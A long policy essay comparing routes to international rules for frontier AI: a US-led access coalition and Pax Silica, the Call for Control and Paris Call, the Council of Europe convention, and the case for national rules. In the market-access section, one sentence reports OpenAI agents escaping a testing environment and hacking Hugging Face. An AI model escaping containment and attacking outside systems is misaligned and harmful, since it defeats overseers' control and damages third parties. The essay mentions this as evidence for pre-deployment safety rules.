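The summit took place while Anthropic's models were still offline, but the leaders' official texts do not mention the restriction. Their main passage on frontier AI is one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also ask the Cyber Expert Group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify best practices, and encourage cybersecurity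 agencies to talk to other G7 groups.

This was modest but of some use. The simulated cyberattacks that G7 finance ministers and central bankers agreed on in October are the sort of work the paragraph covers. But the paragraph sets no rules for developers and promises no one access. The same statement calls on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

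Bitter quotes a second commitment, which is not from the growth statement, in which the leaders agreed to the sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing "artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". This is close to what Altman wanted from his forum, but the wording is broad enough to cover software that recommends videos to teenagers. There is no indication in the quoted passage of who would write the standards or by when.

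The leaders also discussed a coalition, a forum and a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, but adopted none of them.

### How access could produce common rules

The argument for American leadership depends on a particular mechanism. Suppose a Dutch bank wants to use a restricted American model to look for flaws in its payment system.

1. The developer is in the United States, so the US government can allow or forbid the sale.
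2. Washington offers to allow it if the Netherlands accepts certain conditions. These might include checking who uses the model, protecting it from theft, reporting serious incidents and recognising an agreed safety test.
3. The Dutch government accepts, because otherwise Dutch banks would have weaker defences than their competitors abroad.
4. Germany, Japan and others want the same model and accept the same conditions.

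Once enough countries have agreed to the conditions, they amount to a common minimum standard, without a treaty among all the countries. Unlike the Hiroshima process, this arrangement gives each country a practical reason to keep its promises, since it could lose access to the model if it breaks them.

Nuclear energy provides a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a country must sign an agreement with the United States before it can receive major American nuclear exports. It typically promises to use them peacefully, accept inspections and not pass them on without American consent. These agreements spread similar conditions to many countries. But American influence declined as other countries began exporting reactors, and in the 1970s the main suppliers had to negotiate common guidelines with one another. The United States could lose its influence over AI more quickly if foreign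 models catch up.

The bigger difficulty is that conditions of access mostly govern the people who use a model. They can require a Dutch bank to guard its passwords, but they do not make Anthropic or OpenAI test a model properly before releasing it. Unless the United States also imposed the coalition's rules on its own developers, the coalition would control who gets dangerous models but do little to make those models safer. Imposing the rules would have a large effect, because a single government's decision would cover most frontier models.

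Partner countries would also want a say in the conditions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Without a say, other governments would just be following American export policy.

### The trusted partners scheme

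The scheme the G7 discussed at Évian would have been a first attempt at this exchange. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report, explains that the trusted partners could be countries or companies, which would use American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. European leaders lobbied to be included. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that access was in both sides' interest because American and European financial systems are connected. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted intensive coordination with Washington and said the technology should be available to all countries.

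Nobody published criteria for choosing the partners or conditions for them to meet. In practice the United States would decide, since it controls the exports. Macron expected progress within weeks, but by early December the G7 had not announced a scheme.

The existing American programme is for companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September, a "trusted partner" programme gave companies access to the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as confusing. If companies do not know what they must do to qualify, the programme cannot spread common rules, however much they want to join.

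Britain's experience is also discouraging. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, had routinely tested frontier models before their release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

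The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. This helps cooperation on testing. But the administration withdrew and restored permission within weeks, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies and runs a leading testing institute. A smaller country with less to offer could hardly expect more certainty.

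### Pax Silica

The United States already leads an international coalition on AI, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to the signatories' economic security. Jacob Helberg, the American official who started the initiative, thinks the G7 and G20 are poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

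Governments have signed three separate texts under the initiative, which are easy to confuse.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Strengthen supply chains and coordinate on economic security |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Expand access to AI and encourage its development and use |
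| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure |

The membership figures for the first two texts, from ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), show that Washington can assemble a coalition quickly when it wants one. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed the original declaration on 23 June, while the US order against Anthropic was still in force. They were evidently willing to work with the United States on chips and minerals even when it was denying them a model.

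Pax Silica is not the entente of democracies that Amodei described in 2024. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan among the members, and none of them is a democracy. The G7 members Canada, France and Italy were not on the list in June.

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" and explains in a footnote that some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence. The signatories agree that they need to protect sensitive technology that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage if stolen or illicitly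 acquired. They also agree that they need to protect the infrastructure on which supply chains depend, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They describe protecting both as "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups.

None of this concerns model safety as the G7's digital ministers discussed it. The declaration has no provisions for testing models before release, reporting incidents or preparing for people losing control of an AI system. It mentions the misuse of sensitive technologies only as one reason to protect them. A developer could comply fully with the declaration and still release a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon.

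Safeguards on a model are of little use if someone steals the model and removes them. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with the security and resilience of "super intelligence" and could perhaps take on testing later. The other four would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply chains, and secure industrial hubs.

Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign in the same week, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, but there is no sign that they did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still reported ten signatories, though its dateline was 17 November, so it could have missed a late signature. The European Commission is not among the ten either. Its official Roberto Viola signed the original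 declaration for the EU in June, but that signature does not commit the EU to the San Francisco text.

Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### Buying AI that someone else can switch off

Macron objected to the restrictions mainly on commercial grounds. Japan Today reports that he said making Mythos more widely available was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

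This is probably too strong as a prediction about the near future. The restriction lasted eighteen days and affected models so new that few customers could have depended on them. Just after it ended, the Commission said it was looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. Buyers will accept some risk if the alternatives are clearly worse, particularly in cybersecurity, where an attacker may be using the better model.

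Macron's argument is more convincing over a horizon of several years. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this prediction because it hopes to sell those governments an alternative, but European governments are already paying for technology of their own.

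Supporters can reply that a coalition would solve the problem by setting clear conditions, so that a country would know in advance what it had to do to keep its access instead of waiting for the next letter from the Commerce Department. This is a good reply, but it requires the United States to limit its own freedom to cut partners off, for example by giving notice, publishing its reasons and allowing an appeal. It could still keep an exception for emergencies. Nobody at Évian reported an American offer of this kind, and without one a coalition would not address Macron's complaint.

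### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the proposal. When Amodei spoke, it was negotiating with the administration to restore its models, and a coalition with agreed rules on access would help it win back foreign customers. Excluding China from the chip trade would also slow some of its competitors. Google and OpenAI would benefit in similar ways, and large companies can usually afford the cost of new standards more easily than small ones.

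This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not make it wrong. Amodei had argued for a coalition of democracies well before the restriction, although his company already competed with Chinese developers then. Some who have no model to sell have reached similar conclusions. *Allies and partners*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls for coalitions across borders, interoperable standards and shared public institutions, with the United States at the centre. Altman told the leaders at Évian not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

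It would be more revealing to know which rules the companies would accept against their own interests. Public accounts of the lunch do not describe what would happen to a model that failed a common test. In exchange for access to foreign markets, developers would give up real control if a failure could delay a release, but fairly little if it led only to a published report. Governments could settle this by writing the standards themselves, with technical advice from people the developers do not employ.

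### A coalition without a willing leader

Nearly six months after Évian, there was still no coalition on model safety. Supporters might answer that binding results do not have to come from the G7. The Commerce Department's order was binding and Anthropic obeyed it immediately, which no G7 declaration could have achieved. If the United States chose to attach safety conditions to access, it could start with two or three partners and add others later, as it has done with Pax Silica.

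The case for a coalition led by the United States assumes that Washington wants common safety rules. Axios noted in June that the administration's tone had shifted after years of calling for light regulation, since it had introduced voluntary safety testing and restricted exports. In September, however, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He could still favour a smaller coalition led by the United States, but the following month his government declined to join even the other six G7 members in a non-binding statement on frontier AI.

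The conditions the United States has put to its partners also discourage strict regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the AI Opportunity Statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. American leadership could therefore produce common rules that restrict what governments may ask of developers, roughly the opposite of what Amodei and Hassabis proposed.

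The new working groups will give some indication of Pax Silica's direction. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants discussed in November what the groups could deliver over the next six months. The case for an American-led coalition will be much stronger if the group on security and resilience has proposed common tests for frontier models by May 2027. If it has dealt only with theft and sabotage, governments that want safety rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

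## The case for common safety rules that do not wait for Washington

The G7 cannot issue a joint declaration on frontier AI without the agreement of the United States, which it did not get in October 2026. Some governments therefore want to adopt shared safety requirements for frontier models now, with at least some of them eventually binding in law, and let the United States join whenever it wishes. Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands have been among the most active. Their leaders signed both of the main texts supporting this approach, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the Paris Call in November.

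Researchers had asked for something stricter a year earlier. The French Center for AI Safety and two other organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with support from more than 300 prominent figures and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do, and to enforce the agreement. In early December 2026, governments were still far from an agreement.

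Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, also wants countries to build advanced AI together. Paris Peace Forum (2025) summarises a blueprint that he wrote with institutes in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. In it, they urge states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, because so few actors control the most capable AI. If this worked, the participating governments would have their own frontier developer to regulate, but building one would be slow and very expensive.

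### The middle powers argument

Middle powers are countries with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for cooperation among them. He argued that great powers can act alone for now because they have the markets and military strength to dictate terms. Middle powers that negotiate alone with a dominant country do so from weakness, and end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating. They should therefore act together, he said, or others will make decisions at their expense.

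Carney applied this to AI when he called for like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies with the largest data centres. The trusted partners scheme illustrates his concern, since European leaders lobbied to join it without knowing its conditions.

In *The West's Last Chance*, a late 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, contrasts multilateralism, in which countries work through common rules and institutions, with multipolarity, in which a few great powers make deals with one another. Smaller countries are safer under multilateralism, because in a multipolar order the great powers don't need to consult them. Stubb also recommends "values-based realism", by which a country keeps its own values but works with governments that do not share all of them. Carney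 borrowed the idea at Davos and credited Stubb.

Both men wrote mainly about trade and security, but their argument also applies quite well to AI. A safety rule is more useful to Finland if it also covers Finland's neighbours, and a developer is more likely to answer a letter from twenty governments than from one.

The argument is weaker on how firmly the middle powers would stick together. Carney also favours different coalitions for different problems, which helps to explain why he could reportedly accept American leadership at Évian in June and sign a text without the United States in September. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control and, eight weeks later, the American-led San Francisco Declaration. The two texts are compatible, since one is about safety and the other about supply chains, but these governments might not side with the coalition if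 they had to choose.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the call, which leaders issued on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly in New York. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
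2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

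The first demand is the strictest, but the leaders addressed it to the wrong people, because a company can make testing mandatory only for its own staff. Only a legislature can bind the company's competitors, and none of the leaders promised to propose such a law. The third demand is the most ambitious, but it asks only for an institution to be explored, which does not commit anyone to creating one. The leaders also did not ask developers to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, although several heads of AI companies had suggested that earlier in the month.

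The list of 21 September has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Twelve of the countries are EU members or close European partners: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because both the president and prime minister of Finland signed.

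Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list. France was not on it, and Stanciuc also names the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India as absent. The leaders left the call open for others to join.

This broad group includes countries that are not democracies. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies where voters cannot change the government, and Kazakhstan is an authoritarian state. Stubb's realism would allow for this, and a model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous under any form of government. Still, a coalition that includes authoritarian governments will probably find it harder to agree on issues such as surveillance or whistleblower protection than on tests for biological weapons.

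### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

The Paris Call came seven weeks later, and this time companies signed too. The text that Canada's Prime Minister published sets out a framework for cooperation with three commitments.

The first is the common framework for evaluation and risk management. Evaluators would focus on dangerous misuse and loss of control, and the evaluation network would help make their results comparable.

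In the second, on responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. Policymakers would also clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, according to ABC Color.

NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the third commitment as sharing information and developing early warning systems. The signatories would also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on incidents.

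The promise of strict compliance could matter most of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect agreed in principle that public authorities should set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. But the promise has no effect in a country whose authorities have neither written nor recognised any such standards.

The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only France was not already on the September list, so the Paris Call added more companies than countries. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio founded.

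Google, Meta and xAI are not among the ten. Google's absence is a little surprising after Demis Hassabis's proposal at Évian, although he wanted the United States to lead. A common evaluation framework without these three companies would not cover several of the most capable models.

President Macron exaggerated when he wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part without signing, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who joined remotely. Bessent's participation suggests that Washington wanted to know what the others were planning.

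Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. A signatory that never publishes an evaluation would therefore not miss a deadline or pay a fine.

The communiqué also lists no EU official among its participants, although the UN and the OECD sent representatives. This is a serious gap because Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU's single market, where the EU's AI Act already sets the rules for general-purpose models. They have little room to impose separate conditions on the sale of a model. Norway usually adopts single-market law too. That leaves Canada and Bahrain as the only two of the six signatories free to set their own conditions, and together they are a small market.

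### A treaty that already exists

Supporters of binding rules can build on an existing treaty. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and several took part in the negotiations.

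The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with those values. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm. It also requires them to have a system for managing risk, which should include testing AI systems before first use "where appropriate". This is the closest the convention comes to the pre-deployment testing in the Call for Control. The convention has no capability thresholds and no special rules for frontier models.

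Two limits on the convention's scope matter for frontier AI, and the first concerns private companies. A government must address the risks created by companies that are not acting for a public authority, but it can decide how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the lack of clarity about the private sector, which develops and deploys much of the technology.

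The second limit is national security. Opinio Juris describes a blanket exemption for activities that protect national security interests, whoever carries them out. A government could therefore use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in another country's networks without having to apply the convention. Cyberattacks are one of the dangers that worry the G7 most, so the convention leaves out a good part of the problem.

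By 23 October 2026 the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

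Signing still has some legal effect, because a country that signs a treaty must not act to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. But signing lets governments claim credit early. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now mostly sends a signal. Portfolio suggests that governments may hesitate to ratify partly because ratification would set up a regular conference of the parties. The conference could not punish anyone, but over time it could settle what the convention's vague wording requires.

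The history of the treaty negotiations supports the case for not waiting. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated them. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' own use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. European negotiators accepted a more flexible text to get a treaty with global reach. Two years after signing, the United States has not ratified it, so the Europeans' concession has secured only an American signature.

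But other governments wanted flexibility too. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the United States on obligations for private companies, and several EU governments thought broad participation mattered more than ambitious wording. A coalition without the United States might therefore produce a text almost as vague. Other governments are also mostly to blame for the delay in ratification, since Norway, Switzerland and Britain could have brought the convention close to entering into force without Washington.

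The table compares how some of the main governments have responded to these texts and to the American-led declaration of November 2026.

| Government | Call for Control | Paris Call | Council of Europe convention | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Finland | Signed | Signed | Through the EU | No |
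| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Through the EU | No |
| France | Not on the list of 21 September | Signed | Through the EU | No |
| Germany | Signed | No | Through the EU | No |
| EU | Commission president signed | No | Ratified | No |
| Britain | No | Attended only | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | No | Attended only | Signed | Signed |
| United States | No | Attended only | Signed | Signed |

Canada and Norway have worked without the great powers before, when they led the negotiation of the 1997 Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined but hardly used such mines for decades afterwards, which suggests that a treaty can affect a country outside it. The precedent is weaker now that Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, have left the treaty because they fear Russia. Governments may also abandon AI rules if they come to see frontier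 models as weapons they need.

### Market access

The main objection to this approach is that most frontier developers are based outside the coalition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but rules for those two alone would have little effect on the most capable models and could hold back the only large developers the coalition has.

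Supporters answer that a government can regulate what companies sell in its country, wherever their headquarters are. The EU made phone manufacturers adopt a common charging socket, and in 2023 Apple changed its iPhones worldwide because that was simpler than making two versions. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect". Similarly, if a developer has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Canada and fixes what it finds, American customers could get the safer model too.

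Whether a developer would comply depends on what it would lose by leaving the coalition's markets. Suppose its yearly margin there, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving those customers, is $1.5 billion. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Yearly cost of the rules | Margin left if the developer stays | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common set of moderate rules | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion | Comply |
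| One common set of very demanding rules | $2 billion | A loss of $0.5 billion | Perhaps leave |
| Six countries, each with its own moderate rules | 6 × $0.3 billion = $1.8 billion | A loss of $0.3 billion | Perhaps leave |
| The home government forbids compliance | Any amount | None, since staying would break the law somewhere | Perhaps leave |

In the first case, the developer would stay even if the rules cost somewhat more. If the required tests also delayed new models and cost it two months of margin each year, that would add $0.25 billion. The total would be $0.55 billion, still well below $1.5 billion.

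The third case shows why countries should coordinate even if each one's rules are reasonable. Testing a model costs roughly the same whether the results go to one government or six. If the six accept a single test, the cost stays near $0.3 billion. New members also strengthen the coalition. If the EU joined and the developer's margin rose to $3 billion, the developer would keep $1 billion even under the very demanding rules.

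A developer could stay in the market at a loss for a while if it expected the market to grow, or if it feared leaving customers to a competitor. It could also offer the coalition an older model and keep the newest for customers elsewhere. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld new versions of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Businesses in the coalition would complain about losing a model, and governments would have to decide whether the rule was worth losing it. The threat to exclude a developer is more credible if customers have a decent alternative, which is one reason European governments are investing in European models.

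In the fourth case, Washington tells a developer not to hand over test results and can fine it or restrict its business at home. The developer would then obey its own government even if following the coalition's rules cost nothing. This is plausible, since the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June and the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from British testers. The United States could also use trade retaliation to press the coalition to drop its rules.

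Another weakness of market access is that some of the danger arises before a model reaches any market. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would have come too late. The coalition could instead make safe testing and prompt incident reports a condition of selling any model, but it would then be supervising work inside American laboratories, and the American government would be much more likely to object.

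### Chip-making equipment

More dramatically, the Dutch government could in theory refuse export licences for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines until American AI developers met the coalition's rules. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. German firms supply essential parts, including the mirrors. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan use the machines to make the chips on which American developers train their models.

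This would be a clumsy way to enforce a safety test. TSMC could keep using the machines it already owns, so the shortage would take time to reach an AI developer. By then it would also have hurt phone makers, carmakers and hospitals, including those in the coalition. The Dutch government could speed this up by stopping ASML from servicing existing machines, but that would do even more damage. The United States could also retaliate directly, because ASML's machines contain American components.

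The Dutch have restricted these exports before, but to China and under American pressure. They have also joined Pax Silica, so they do not seem ready to use ASML against American companies.

ASML may be more valuable to the coalition as an investor and partner. On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, convened ASML, Mistral AI and six other European companies, which promised to work on joint AI projects, according to enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in 2030–2035, but it is promoting the plan, so its estimate deserves caution. The initiative is about industry, not safety. Still, if it produces good European models, the coalition's members will have less to fear from a developer that threatens to leave.

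### Public procurement and evaluation

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. A health ministry could require an independent test report for any model it considers, often without a new law. The United States already does something similar with cloud computing, where companies must pass a common security assessment, known as FedRAMP, before federal agencies use their services. If the coalition's members all asked for the same report, a developer could prepare it once and bid in every member country.

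A procurement condition is gentler than a ban because private customers could still buy any model, but it is also weaker. A developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers could ignore the public sector, and a government that turned down the best model might have worse cyber defences than its country's banks. The condition would probably work best for companies that already want government contracts, which tend to be the more cooperative ones.

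Skill in evaluation is useful in a different way, because good outside testers can help developers. They may find flaws that a developer missed, and customers are more likely to trust their verdict than the developer's own. They can also help governments write rules that address real dangers at a tolerable cost, which keeps the coalition closer to the first row of the example than the second.

But some of the best testers work for governments that have not joined the coalition. Libnanews reports that at the Paris meeting, Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and Sanae Takaichi cited the expertise of Japan's institute. The coalition could still work with both institutes through the evaluation network, to which several coalition members belong.

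Even excellent testers need access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it without permission. Evaluators outside the United States can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models once they are on public sale, but to test them before release, they need the developer's consent and depend on Washington not objecting.

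## The case for national rules and no new international body

Donald Trump's administration would let each government write its own rules for AI, apply them through the regulators it already has, and cooperate with others when it chooses. A country could take this position and still regulate AI strictly, but it would not share decisions about its rules with anyone else.

Lawyers and economists worked out much of the case for national rules long before frontier models existed, in debates about banks, company law and local taxes. Their arguments are stronger than those in most political speeches on the subject, and they were fairly clear about when national rules work well.

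### Mistakes that everyone makes at once

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early have to guess what will go wrong. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wants governments to "regulate practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm, Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* similarly attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful.

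If a guess about AI turns out to be wrong, a country can amend its own law, but changing an international agreement usually takes longer. A 1929 treaty limited what an airline owed for the death or injury of a passenger on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300. Many governments came to think this was far too low, but they did not agree on a full replacement until 1999.

Common rules can also spread a mistake. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made this argument about the Basel standards for banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Basel requires banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, but assets classed as safer count at less than their full value. Under the original rules, a $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted at half its value and required only $4.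 Later rules counted highly rated mortgage securities at a fifth of their value, so $100 of them required only $1.60. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy the same assets, and many got into trouble together when American mortgages failed. The same could happen if every country accepted one test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, because developers everywhere would build their models to pass it.

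However, Romano proposed keeping the Basel system and letting countries depart from it if other members reviewed the departure and found no danger to the wider financial system. Her proposal is closer to a flexible common floor than to the White House's position.

The argument also has less force against voluntary arrangements, which governments can revise quickly, as the OECD did with its questionnaire. Huang's advice to wait for actual harm is sensible only if the harm is small enough to recover from, and waiting until someone has used a model to make a biological weapon would be waiting too long.

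### Who can afford the rules

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that when a huge company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. The economist George Stigler had argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

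There is some evidence from technology that regulation can favor the largest firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied websites just after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. The websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the heads of the largest AI developers ask the G7 for common standards.

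But separate national rules can be even harder on small companies. Suppose one common set of rules costs a developer $20 million a year, while eight national sets cost $5 million each, or $40 million in total. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20% of it on the common rules or 40% on the national ones, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% or 0.4%. The small company is better off with common rules unless they cost more than $40 million. Supporters of national rules could answer that common rules would cost more than that, because large companies have more influence over one international negotiation than over eight legislatures. That is possible, but large companies can also afford lobbyists in eight capitals.

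### Countries as laboratories

If several countries regulate AI in different ways, everyone can see which rules work. In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Economists added a theory of competition. Charles Tiebout, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), described people moving to the towns whose taxes and services suited them best, which gave each town a reason to offer a good combination. Romano applied similar reasoning to American company law, arguing that companies' freedom to choose the state in which they incorporate pushes states to write laws that investors value.

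In regulating AI, Japan might rely on published reports while the EU requires developers to assess their models and Britain invests in government testers. After a few years, each could copy the methods that had reduced accidents at a tolerable cost. A government could also experiment on a small scale with a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules.

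National rules let countries test different approaches. This is probably the best argument for them at present, because nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier models well. A common standard adopted in 2026 would stop some of these experiments before they had produced any results.

### Rules that voters can change

Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but they have much less control over an international body. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told Fox News that the White House wanted its allies to have rules for each sector "tailored to each nation's priorities" (Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*). The economist Dani Rodrik makes the democratic argument more fully in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). He thinks democracies have a right to protect their own social arrangements, and international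 rules should be thin enough to leave them room to do so.

Rodrik's argument applies to strict regulation as much as to light regulation. If Europeans vote for strict AI rules, other governments should respect that choice. But the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax its digital rules, according to Eastland.

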